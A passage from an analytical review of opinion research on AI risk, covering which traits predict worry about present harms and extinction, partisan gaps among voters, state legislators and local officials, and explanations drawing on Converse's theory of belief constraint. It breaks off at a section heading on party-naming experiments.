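Background traits poorly predicted which group a person belonged to, with a pseudo-R² (roughly, variance explained for a categorical outcome) of 0.025. Rafe and colleagues describe the Extreme Alarm group as disproportionately Republican because Republicans had 1.20 times Democrats' odds of belonging to it. But that ratio is for people with the same ideology, and each step towards conservatism on a five-point scale multiplied the odds by 0.90. A Republican two steps to the right of a Democrat would therefore have nearly the same odds as the Democrat (1.20 × 0.90² ≈ 0.97 times).

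The study therefore provides evidence of a general worry about present harms, but it can't show whether that worry extends to catastrophe. If the study had included several questions about extinction, the same method might have found a group that feared extinction but cared little about bias.

### Which traits go with which worries

The survey by Travis M. comes closest to testing the same predictors on both kinds of worry. Participants rated their concern about 16 subjects, including superintelligence, defined as AI that far surpasses humans and may shape civilisation in harmful ways. Superintelligence ranked thirteenth in average concern. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, and AI's own suffering ranked last.

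Travis M. then correlated each worry with each of 12 traits. The table includes every worry that correlated more strongly than 0.15 with at least one of the four traits shown. A dash marks a weaker correlation.

| Worry | Conservatism | Spirituality | Religiosity | Being a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality | −0.22 | – | – | 0.17 |
| Bias and discrimination | −0.16 | – | – | – |
| Relationships with AI | – | 0.21 | 0.19 | – |
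| Autonomous weapons | – | 0.25 | – | 0.17 |
| Superintelligence | – | 0.20 | – | – |
| Suffering of AI | – | 0.16 | 0.16 | – |

If general worry were the only link between traits and specific fears, then:

trait's correlation with a fear = trait's correlation with general worry × fear's correlation with general worry

Conservatism predicted concern about inequality even though it did not predict overall concern, which suggests that people's values affect some fears directly. This is unsurprising, since conservatives tend to worry less about inequality whatever causes it.

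But the pattern doesn't divide present harms from catastrophe. Spirituality was about equally related to worry about superintelligence and worry about people's relationships with AI, which are already common. No trait was strongly related to worry about job loss. The survey was also too small to detect modest differences. With about 400 people and two worries that correlate at 0.48, a trait's correlations with them must differ by about 0.10 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Conservatism's correlation with worry about superintelligence could have been as strong as −0.15 without appearing in the results, and −0.15 is not reliably different from conservatism's −0.22 correlation with worry about inequality.

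It may be a mistake to treat bias and job loss as one kind of fear. Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* reports that voters of every party, especially younger ones, raised job loss as a top concern, while misinformation came up more among older voters and women. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) analysed the fears that 330 Americans described in their own words. Fewer jobs came up 144 times and bias only 26 times. AI becoming uncontrollable, often treated as a specialist's fear, came up 49 times.

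### Does reading about extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics of the focus on existential risk argue that extinction and present harms worry different people, and that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the second claim in three experiments with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British.

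Participants were randomly assigned to read nothing or to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate risks or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

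Reading about existential risk made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It also made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harm, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase was not significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after the same correction. The larger third experiment found a small, non-significant difference in the opposite direction (0.11 points), so the earlier result may have been due to chance.

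The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites these findings as evidence that worries about AI usually go together. The experiments are evidence against one worry displacing the other, at least straight after reading. They are weaker evidence that one worry increases the other, because ratings of immediate harm rose reliably only in the first experiment, where the question mixed what AI could do with what it was likely to do.

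Hoes and Gilardi also ran a factor analysis, which looks for answers that rise and fall together, and found that existential and immediate risks formed separate factors. Travis M. had found one dominant factor. The two results are compatible because separate factors can still be correlated. Travis M.'s survey also had only one question on superintelligence, so it could hardly have produced a separate factor for catastrophe.

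Concern about catastrophic risk could still distract institutions from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. A government could move money from work on discrimination to work on extinction risk even if no voter had become less worried about discrimination.

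### Who worries about extinction

In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival from AI, and about half of them were very concerned. When asked to choose, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming humanity.

The question separates fears by who is to blame, not by how soon the harm comes or how bad it is, so the 52% doesn't show that most people care more about present harms. Both options were about harm to humanity, and a terrorist who used AI to design a deadly virus would be misusing AI and could also cause a catastrophe. Trust in governments and companies might predict fear of misuse, while the amount of agency a person sees in machines might predict fear of autonomous AI.

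Left-right identity has become a predictor of worry about extinction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. If the two groups were equal in size, ideology would explain about 3% of the variance in concern in 2026, compared with 0.1% in 2023.

In Pew's figures on general concern, Democrats moved 20 points relative to Republicans over those years. On extinction, liberals moved by the same amount relative to conservatives, from 3 points less concerned to 17 points more. The comparison is rough because one series divides people by party and the other by ideology. Still, we would have little reason to expect the two gaps to move together like this if the two worries had unrelated causes.

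In two 2023 polls, age predicted general worry about AI and fear of extinction in opposite directions. When Pew asked about AI in general, older people were much more worried than young adults. But in a YouGov poll, adults under 30 were twice as likely as people aged 65 and over to be concerned about AI ending humanity.

Young people may find the end of humanity more believable whatever the cause, since the age gap was about as wide for asteroids as for AI. Older people's general worry about AI may also be fairly mild. Rafe and colleagues found in 2024 that people aged 65 and over were less likely than those aged 30 to 49 to be in the most alarmed group, even though the questions were about present harms.

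Personality seems to predict worry about present harms and worry about catastrophic risk in similar ways. In *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 402 Americans in June 2023, half of whom had first used a chatbot for at least ten minutes. "P(doom)" commonly means a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. People who were more agreeable, less neurotic, less lonely or more comfortable with technology had more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. In other American and Japanese samples, people who were more agreeable or less neurotic were also more favourable in their ordinary attitudes to AI.

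That similarity may partly come from the questions. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) quotes two of the statements, "I worry that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world". The first expresses general worry, and neither measures how likely respondents think an outcome is. The study is therefore better evidence of who feels gloomy about AI than of who expects extinction.

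Working in the technology industry seems to make little difference to concern about human extinction. In YouGov's survey on technology in general, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned about technology ending the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans.

### Expecting a catastrophe and worrying about one

The share of Americans who expect AI to cause human extinction depends heavily on how the question is asked. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of respondents in a September poll saw at least a moderate risk. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned. Many people evidently worry about extinction without thinking it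 likely, which is reasonable given how severe it would be.

Naming a cause can also raise reported concern. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 43% of Americans were concerned about the end of the human race in general, fewer than were concerned about AI or several other specific causes. Logically, anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also fear the end of humanity.

Conversely, some people expect a catastrophe but give it little priority. In Jain's poll, 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but didn't name AI. About 2% did both. Roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely therefore named AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes the comparison inexact, but expecting extinction was clearly a poor predictor of naming AI as a top issue. Voters who expect extinction may still be frightened of AI but put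 the cost of living and healthcare ahead of it.

Researchers can avoid this confusion by asking separate questions, as *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* did for extinction from any cause. In one of its studies, 251 Americans said whether extinction within 100 years would be good or bad, rated how bad it would be from 1 to 7, and estimated its likelihood as a percentage. They then ranked reducing the risk of extinction against seven other goals, such as better healthcare and fewer car crashes.

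*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) measured the likelihood and impact of AI risks separately, asking 400 registered voters about 18 scenarios, from discrimination and loss of privacy to terrorism and extinction. Hoes and Gilardi did the same. Their participants thought existential risks were less likely than immediate ones but rated their impacts roughly equally. Few people can think extinction would be no worse than widespread misinformation, so the ten-point scale may have been too short to show the difference.

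With separate answers, a researcher could find out how a trait affects worry about catastrophe:

worry about catastrophe = *a* + *b*₁ × perceived likelihood + *b*₂ × perceived severity + *b*₃ × trait + error

People who expect AI to become very powerful may worry more because they think a catastrophe is more likely. If so, that expectation should add little to the prediction of worry once the equation includes perceived likelihood. Neuroticism could instead make a person more frightened of the same 5% chance, in which case its coefficient, *b*₃, would stay positive even with likelihood included. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations by measuring worry alone.

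People may also find extinction hard to connect with their own lives. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about it have not produced lasting public engagement because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the warnings involve them personally. They think messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more effectively. Their explanation fits Jain's figures, but describing a harm more vividly doesn't always make people more worried. Travis M. gave a random half of the participants longer descriptions with examples, and their average concern was only 0.14 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, which was not statistically significant.

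## How politicians and experts differ from the public

Politicians make policy for a living, so their opinions about AI might follow ideology more closely than the public's do. Between 2020 and 2023, American officials divided sharply by party over what government should do about AI, but much less over the harm they expected from it. Technical experts differ from the public mainly in viewing AI more favourably.

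### Converse on constraint

Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, argued that political elites hold opinions that fit together ideologically, while most citizens do not. He used the term "constraint" for how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. A legislator who insists on balanced budgets and tax cuts probably also opposes more welfare spending, but the same prediction fails for a voter who supports that legislator because of the tax cuts. In surveys of the time, Americans who wanted more welfare services were, if anything, keener than others on lower taxes.

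Converse thought that most constraint comes from other people rather than logic. A few people combine ideas into packages, and everyone else learns which ideas go together, often without learning why. The packages can change. By 1964 the American temperance movement seemed to belong to the small-town right, but eighty years earlier it had important allies on the urban left.

Converse's argument implies that politicians would connect a new issue such as AI to their other opinions before voters do. It doesn't imply that either side will be more worried. A conservative could oppose AI regulation as a burden on business or support it as a defence of workers and families, depending on which of their other opinions they connect it to. A wider party gap among politicians than among voters would support Converse's argument, regardless of which party is more worried.

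Later research mostly supports Converse on citizens. Coppock and Green (2020), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, cite an estimate that only about 20% to 40% of Americans hold constrained opinions. In their own experiments, changing people's opinions on one issue hardly moved their opinions on related issues, even among elites, whose opinions were more consistent to begin with. Coppock and Green suggest that elites stay consistent partly because others criticise them when they don't. If so, politicians would need a party position on AI that others could hold them to, because thinking harder about the issue would not be enough to make their views consistent.

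### State legislators

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied American state legislators before the parties had settled on positions on AI. In December 2021 they emailed all 7,355 legislators on their list, and 129 offices in 44 states completed the survey. The last column of the table gives the variance that party would explain in two equal-sized groups, calculated as it was earlier for the public.

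| Legislators' answer | Democrats | Republicans | Variance explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons: risks outweigh benefits | 65% | 29% | 13% |
| Police use of AI: risks outweigh benefits | 51% | 18% | 12% |
| Governments should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% | 8% |
| Automating work: risks outweigh benefits | 30% | 18% | 2% |
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 0.5% |
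| Personalised recommendations: risks outweigh benefits | 53% | 48% | 0.3% |
| Driverless cars: risks outweigh benefits | 28% | 31% | 0.1% |

Measured by variance explained, the widest party gaps are about twice as large as the widest among the public in 2026. They concern policing, the military and the role of government, which divided the parties long before AI. Republicans were also about 31 points less supportive of expanding the government's expertise in AI, and they ranked private companies much higher among the groups that policymakers should listen to. The policing question probably widened the gap on that issue by including civil rights groups' objection that AI policing systems increase arrests in minority neighbourhoods.

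The parties did not differ significantly on general questions. Almost everyone (96%) wanted careful management of AI, and 65% wanted to start regulating it immediately. But this is weak evidence that the parties agree, because the sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, and chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 18 points.

The response rate of about 2% is another problem, because the invitation told legislators that the survey was about AI, and those interested in the subject were probably more likely to reply. Pew's cumulative response rate is also low, at 3%, but people join its panel without knowing that a survey will be about AI. The respondents resembled all state legislators in gender and time in office, but these comparisons can't show whether they were unusually interested in AI. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators,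 and staff could answer on a legislator's behalf. These problems could have widened or narrowed the party gaps, so the percentages are rough, although gaps of more than 30 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

Jacobson and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of answers that account for most of the differences between people. The analysis covered 12 measures, including party, for the 91 legislators with complete answers. The main component accounted for 53.9% of the variation and ran from enthusiasm for innovation to support for ethics and regulation. Party had little to do with this component and belonged to a separate one, which accounted for 21% of the variation and also reflected a preference for listening to the public.

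Legislators' opinions about AI therefore fitted together, but not mainly along party lines. This constraint was narrow, because a legislator's view of innovation could predict their view of AI regulation, but not necessarily their views of taxes or welfare. The design made this result likely, because several questions involved nearly the same choice between innovation and caution. Jacobson and colleagues also left out the questions on particular uses of AI, including policing and weapons, where the party gaps were widest, so the analysis probably understates how much party shaped legislators' opinions.

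### When AI bills divide the parties

Jacobson and colleagues examined how legislators handled four state AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. They propose four triggers of partisanship: how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who campaigns for or against the bill, and which existing policy area the bill falls into.

A 2019 Idaho bill covered algorithms that estimate whether a defendant can safely be released before trial. It originally required proof that the algorithms were free of bias. After opponents disputed that bias was a real problem, the Republican sponsor presented the problem as a lack of transparency instead, and the amended bill passed unanimously in a Republican-dominated legislature. The bail insurance industry, which would lose business if courts used algorithms instead of bail, also helped the bill pass. Businesses threatened by AI can therefore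 pull Republicans towards regulation.

In Illinois, support for regulating AI in hiring varied with the policy tool. Both parties supported a 2019 law that required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. A small group of Republicans voted against a 2021 amendment that required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity if they relied only on AI to choose candidates for in-person interviews.

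Two Colorado bills show how campaigners and policy areas can influence legislators' votes. A 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing set ten insurance associations against twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups, and it passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses spoke against it. Because the bill covered schools as well as the police, its supporters could avoid arguing only about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping", which means attaching a new issue to the policy area with the best chance of success.

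Four laws can't show which trigger matters most, because several triggers changed at once. The Colorado insurance bill, for example, raised the subject of race, burdened an established industry and had no academic witnesses. All four bills became law, so the study provides little evidence about bills that party conflict defeated. But the cases fit Converse's account, since legislators split once AI became part of a dispute on which each party already had a position.

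### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, surveyed 690 American local officials in October 2020. Republicans were more supportive of facial recognition for criminal suspects and of AI in the use of military force. Democrats were more supportive of driverless cars and of AI for answering emergency calls and deciding who gets an organ transplant. Party made no significant difference to support for AI in prison sentencing, general monitoring of the population or planning for natural disasters. Officials' party differences evidently depended on the use rather than on AI as such, and conservatives' views also varied by use in the 2021 public survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues. Some of the officials' party differences may be due to chance, because Horowitz and Kahn used a lenient significance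 test that one in ten unrelated traits would pass.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local officials in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later, six months after the release of ChatGPT. The officials were randomly sampled from those serving places with more than 1,000 residents, which makes these surveys better evidence than the survey of legislators.

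Hatz and colleagues report that support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The gap between the parties halved from 32 points to 16, and the share of variance in support explained by party fell from about 11% to 3.5%. However, the difference between the two parties' increases was not statistically significant after controlling for traits such as age and education. Both parties clearly moved towards regulation, but their convergence may be partly due to chance.

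The survey also covered 17 possible effects of AI and 15 specific policies. Party significantly predicted answers about 13 of the policies but only two of the effects. Hatz and colleagues coded Democrats as 0, independents as 1 and Republicans as 2, so the difference between a Democrat and a Republican is twice the published coefficient. The table gives some of these differences on the survey's five-point scales.

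| Subject | How much higher Democrats scored |
|---|---|
| AI will improve quality of life | 0.32 |
| AI will improve physical health | 0.36 |
| Rules to keep AI safe, robust and fair | 0.61 |
| Government regulation of AI in general | 0.73 |
| Checks for bias in AI used for hiring | 0.77 |
| Higher corporate income taxes | 1.32 |
| Universal basic income | 1.72 |

Officials from the two parties were furthest apart on taxes and a basic income, which they would dispute even without AI. They had similar expectations about surveillance, misinformation, jobs and the strength of American democracy. Where their expectations differed, Republicans were more pessimistic, yet they wanted less regulation. This is consistent with officials' views on AI policy depending more on their general view of government than on their estimate of the danger.

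The contrast between policies and effects is probably a little exaggerated. Hatz and colleagues counted "I don't know" answers about AI's effects as neutral, which would shrink any party gap. When they treated those answers as missing, more of the survey's differences became significant. Many officials also had few settled opinions to report, as 54% did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. Converse expected elites to be more consistent partly because they think about political questions more often, but most of these officials had not yet had to think about AI.

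### Canadian politicians and their constituents

*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local Canadian politicians with 5,510 of their constituents through parallel surveys. Surveys of officials alone can't show how officials differ from voters, because their questions and dates rarely match those of public surveys. The paper uses latent class analysis to group people by their theories of how AI affects firms, consumers and workers.

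Politicians most often thought that technology complements workers, making them more productive. Citizens were more likely to think that it replaces them. Politicians also favoured long-term policy responses, while citizens favoured protection from short-term harm. These gaps remained after adjustment for key differences in the groups' make-up.

Politicians may be more hopeful because they think about the whole local economy, while a worker thinks about one job, and because they are in little danger of losing their own jobs to AI. But politicians were more sceptical of technology's economic benefits in places heavily exposed to earlier automation, so local experience matters too. The comparison is good evidence that Canadian politicians view AI's economic effects more favourably than the public does. It does not test constraint, because a group can be more optimistic on average without its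 members' opinions fitting together any better.

*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a related study of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, finds that the public's beliefs about who will win and lose from AI already line up with political preferences. It argues that parties' ability to exploit AI will depend on these beliefs. Voters can therefore form some of the links between their views on AI and their politics without politicians' help.

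### Technical experts

The 425 computing students in the 2021 survey had just finished a graduate course on AI. Nearly all had worked in computing or another technical field, but only 11.8% worked directly on AI, so they were closer to well-informed software engineers than to AI researchers.

On five-point scales, the students scored 1.17 points higher than the public on support for using AI, 1.04 points higher on expecting to benefit personally and 0.82 points higher on expecting society to benefit. They were also slightly more supportive of "careful management" (0.28 points). On government regulation, the difference was only 0.02 points, which could easily be due to chance. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that among the public, seeing more benefit in AI influenced support for using it but not for governing it. If the same is true of experts, their enthusiasm for AI is no reason to expect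 them to oppose regulation.

The students were also about half a standard deviation less individualist and less techno-skeptical than the public, somewhat more egalitarian, and further to the left. They were younger and richer, and 81% were men. There were too few students for O'Shaughnessy and colleagues to separate the effect of technical knowledge from the effects of these traits. People who like AI are also more likely to choose to study it.

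Individualism and egalitarianism were more strongly opposed to each other among the students than among the public. This is a sign that the students' general values were more consistent, but not that their views of AI were. Their support for AI varied much more by use than the public's did. They strongly supported driverless cars, medical diagnosis and the automation of work, but were wary of autonomous weapons, predictive policing and personalised recommendations. Their answers look more like judgements about each technology than uniform enthusiasm for AI.

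In a more recent study cited by Hatz and colleagues, both American voters and AI experts favoured regulation, but voters rated large-scale risks as more likely and more damaging than experts did. AI researchers still gave non-negligible probabilities to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes in the largest recent survey that Hatz and colleagues describe.

High social status may produce some of the same differences without any technical training. The seven-country survey *Governing Artificial Intelligence* compared 1,632 people who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people who had none of these. In its experiment with hypothetical proposals, a safety aim raised a proposal's chance of selection by 8.5 percentage points less in the high-status group than in the other group, while having governments write the rules raised it by 8.6 points more.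 High-status people gave more weight both to innovation, usually a right-wing priority, and to public authority, usually a left-wing one. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory, but it does not support the idea that education and status make opinions about AI more ideological.

### More consistent or more favourable?

The evidence suggests that American politicians are more consistent than the public about policy. Legislators and local officials split by party on regulation, taxes, policing and weapons in ways that match older disputes, but they differed little by party on how dangerous AI is. They were also not especially favourable to AI. Among the local officials, 83% expected it to increase surveillance, and 48% expected fewer local jobs, against 17% who expected more. The Canadian politicians and the computing students were more favourable than the public, but neither comparison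 shows that their opinions about AI were more ideological.

Even the conclusion about American politicians is tentative, because no published study appears to have made the comparison that Converse's theory requires. Researchers would need to ask politicians and voters the same questions, at the same time, about AI and about subjects such as taxes, welfare and crime. They could then calculate:

constraint on AI = average strength of the correlations between opinions on AI and opinions on other issues

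The theory predicts a higher figure for politicians than for the public. Party gaps are only a proxy for this figure, since two parties can differ on average even when their members' opinions on one issue only weakly predict their opinions on another.

Politicians probably respond to arguments in much the same way as the public, even if their views are more consistent. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes Kertzer's review of 162 effects measured in experiments on both elites and the public. More than 98% of the effects ran in the same direction in both groups, and almost 90% did not differ in size. Differences in size may be more common than this, because experiments on elites are usually small and can miss moderate ones. Still, the review fits Coppock and Green's suggestion that elites' consistency comes more from the pressures on them than from how they reason.

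Those pressures have probably grown. The surveys of American officials ended in June 2023, before the wide party gaps of 2026 appeared among the public. In the survey of legislators, Democrats and Republicans were 6 points apart on whether AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern. By September 2026, Democratic and Republican voters were 24 points apart on whether AI's risks were very serious. The questions differ, but the gap between legislators would have to have grown a lot to exceed the current gap between voters. Asking legislators the 2021 questions again would show whether it has.

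## Why left-right identity has predicted so little

Surveys up to 2025 found only weak links between worry about AI and party or left-right identity. At least four explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Opposite influences cancel out | Different parts of conservatism predict worry in opposite directions when researchers measure them separately |
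| Party leaders sent no clear signals | A gap opens once leaders take sides, first among people who follow politics |
| AI covers many uses | Left and right differ on particular uses but not on AI in general |
| Opinions are weakly held | No trait predicts worry well, and people's answers change easily |

### When opposite influences cancel

A left-right scale combines several traits, and these could affect worry in different ways. Suppose that conservatives are more cautious than liberals and that cautious people worry more about AI. Suppose also that conservatives have more faith in markets and that people with this faith worry less. The effect through each trait is the coefficient linking conservatism to the trait multiplied by the coefficient linking the trait to worry. With invented standardised coefficients:

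through caution: 0.3 × 0.3 = +0.09

through faith in markets: 0.4 × (−0.25) = −0.10

total: 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01

Conservatism would then explain about 0.01% of the variance in worry. Caution and faith in markets would together explain about 13%, if they are correlated only through conservatism. A researcher with only a left-right scale would wrongly conclude that political outlook was unrelated to worry about AI.

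Cancellation is easy to test by controlling for one trait at a time. In this example, controlling for faith in markets changes the coefficient on conservatism from −0.01 to +0.09, because only the effect of caution remains. Controlling for caution instead changes it to −0.10. A survey of 1,000 people would usually detect an effect of either size.

The evidence on risk aversion is mixed. In an updated version of *Support for AI Development*, the sociologist Jason Jeffrey Jones reports on an online survey of 8,551 Americans, conducted between April 2024 and May 2026. Each additional point of willingness to take risks, rated from 0 to 10, was associated with 0.20 points more support for developing AI on a seven-point scale, or a difference of about 2 points between the least and most willing. But O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found in 2021 that risk-averse people were more supportive of AI, after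 controlling for techno-skepticism and other values.

The evidence on views about markets is weaker. People on the economic right in Britain were slightly less concerned about AI, while those in a seven-country survey saw slightly more risk. Economic and social views would also need to have opposite effects to cancel out, but in the British data the economic right and social authoritarians were both more favourable than their opposites to five of the eight uses of AI.

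Cancellation also depends on coincidence, because nothing keeps the two influences equal in size. It could explain a small gap in one year, but it is less convincing for small gaps in many surveys with different questions.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an online experiment scheduled for August to November 2026, is designed to test whether a person's economic and social outlooks favour different views on AI. It varies which part of their identity participants reflect on before they divide $100 among four organisations that address different economic and social consequences. If the two outlooks do favour different views, the donations should depend on which part participants reflected on.

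### Leaders who had not taken sides

Converse argued that most people learn from political leaders which opinions belong together. Leaders had given them little to learn from on AI. Battiston and colleagues found that AI and automation did not feature prominently in party platforms or parties' social media posts in Europe or the United States.

They suggest that parties had good reason to wait, since nobody knew which voters would gain or lose from AI and a party could not tell whom to appeal to. They also cite research in which promises to protect workers won less support when the threat was automation or AI than when it was offshoring, so politicians seeking votes had better issues to campaign on.

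Voters did receive some signals about AI from the media. In a study of 7,840 articles, described by Allen for Virginia Tech, liberal-leaning outlets showed more aversion to AI than conservative-leaning ones. Yet Republicans were more worried than Democrats in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, so the tone of partisan news coverage did not determine what each party's voters thought.

Voters can also hear conflicting views of AI from their own political side. According to City Journal, a conservative policy magazine, some people on the right see AI as a source of growth, while others fear for children's safety and dislike the power of big technology companies. On the left, there is hostility to AI over jobs, inequality and the climate, but also optimism about progress.

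A poll from July 2024 shows how a leader's involvement might matter. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024) reports that only 5% of Biden voters and 3% of Trump voters wanted to eliminate AI regulations entirely. But 43% of Republicans favoured repealing President Biden's executive order on AI, 20 points more than Democrats. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the order was a specific policy that people could oppose for its contents. Most Republicans also did not favour repeal, even though a Democratic president had issued the order.

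### One word for many technologies

"AI" covers police cameras, chatbots, medical scans and weapons. If conservatives like some of these more than liberals do and others less, the two groups could answer a question about AI in general the same way on average. Each person's answer would depend on which uses came to mind.

State legislators fit this pattern, since they divided by party over autonomous weapons but not over personalised recommendations. The public's expectations of AI also vary sharply by subject. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that in early 2026, 57% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research, 19% on the economy and 5% on relations between the United States and China. These national figures do not show whether left and right differ on these subjects.

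The variety of AI uses can't be the whole explanation, because political differences are often small even on a single use. In a British survey, politics and background traits together explained at most 5% of the variance in opinions on six of the eight uses. If left and right had strong but opposite reactions to different kinds of AI, the survey should have shown them, because it asked about each use separately.

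### Opinions too weak to line up with anything

Many people may not have thought enough about AI to connect it with their politics. Battiston and colleagues offered participants a small payment for correct answers to some factual questions, but only 24% of their control group knew that large language models work by prediction. When asked to describe in their own words how automation and AI were affecting jobs, 30% gave answers classified as "don't know".

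The experiment's political speeches also had the largest effects on people who started with the opposite view. The optimistic speech reduced demand for government intervention only among pessimists, and the pessimistic speech raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. People with firm opinions would have been more likely to reject the speech they disagreed with.

About 43% of participants said they would sign one of three petitions on AI and automation, but only about 3% did. Signing required leaving the survey for a public website, which would deter some people with strong opinions too.

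AI is also a low priority for most voters. *Do Americans really hate AI?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cites a survey by the pollster David Shor in which AI ranked 29th among the issues Americans considered important. It adds that Americans have disliked social media for ten years without taking much political action. But a person can hold a strong opinion about AI, such as being certain that it is dangerous, and still care more about the rent.

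Weak opinions would make worry harder to predict from any trait, because careless answers add noise. If half the variance in answers were noise, a true correlation of 0.3 would shrink to:

0.3 × √0.5 ≈ 0.21

This would weaken a strong relationship with left-right identity but not remove it. In the 2023 AIMS survey, trust predicted support for slowing AI down much better than political orientation did, so people's answers were consistent enough to reveal a strong political pattern if one existed. Weak opinions are a better explanation when combined with the lack of signals, since people who have thought little about AI depend more on others to tell them which political side it belongs to.

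### Beliefs that already followed party lines

All four explanations assume that politics and opinions of AI were largely unconnected. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, challenges this by finding that voters' theories about who gains and who loses from AI already divide along existing party lines.

Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, explains that the survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians took place in November 2023, through the polling firm YouGov. It asked whether AI would complement workers or replace them, whether it would raise or lower wages, and what would happen to hiring. Latent class analysis then sorted the answers into four groups:

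- **Complementers** think AI makes workers more capable.
- **Substituters** think it replaces them.
- **Skeptics** doubt that it will have the effects people promise.
- **Uncertains** don't know what it will do.

The boundary between the last two groups is unclear. Magistro calls Skeptics highly doubtful, but the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*, a summary of a follow-up project, describes them as lacking decisive views.

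Substituters were more likely to support taxes on automation, heavy regulation of AI and limits on immigration. Complementers preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining and insurance against falling wages. The groups also differed in how they voted.

These findings can be consistent with the small party gaps in worry. Two people can be equally worried about AI while one wants to tax robots and the other wants to retrain workers, so the parties could differ on policy even if their members are equally worried. In a sample this large, even a small link can also be statistically clear.

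The Substituters' preferences also don't fit neatly on a left-right scale. Americans usually associate limits on immigration with the right, and taxes on automation and stricter regulation with the left. A group that favours all three could include voters from both parties.

Borwein and colleagues published in 2026, but they surveyed people in 2023, when a Democrat was president and Republicans were the more worried party. Their results show that politics and beliefs about AI were already connected before the wider gaps of 2026, but not that the connection ran in the same direction then as it does now.

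*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) offers the explanation that voters apply their party's existing ideas about business and labour to AI and tend to adopt their leaders' views. This is plausible, but a survey taken at one point in time can't show whether voters followed their leaders or reached the same view on their own.

### AI compared with other issues

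In February and March 2026, the Annenberg survey asked 1,330 adult citizens whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than President Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have done better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 points on the older issues of immigration, inflation and the economy.

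Even a 65-point gap can be small on this question, which mostly measures what people think of Harris and Trump. A loyal Democrat could answer "better" without knowing either politician's position on AI. The share who expected no difference is more informative. On AI regulation, 22% of each party said Harris would have done about the same, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration and 10% to 12% on inflation and the economy. Evidently, more people thought the choice of president mattered little for AI.

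In the same survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Assuming two equal-sized groups, as in the earlier calculation, party explains about 6% of the variance in these answers, compared with about 44% for the question that names Harris and Trump.

Even the 24-point gap on regulation may partly reflect opinions of the president, because people who say the government has done too little are criticising his administration. When the Vanderbilt University poll reported by Axios asked more simply about regulating AI, Republicans were slightly more in favour than Democrats. The two polls differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that the parties disagree more about the government's record than about whether AI needs rules.

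### Experiments that name a party

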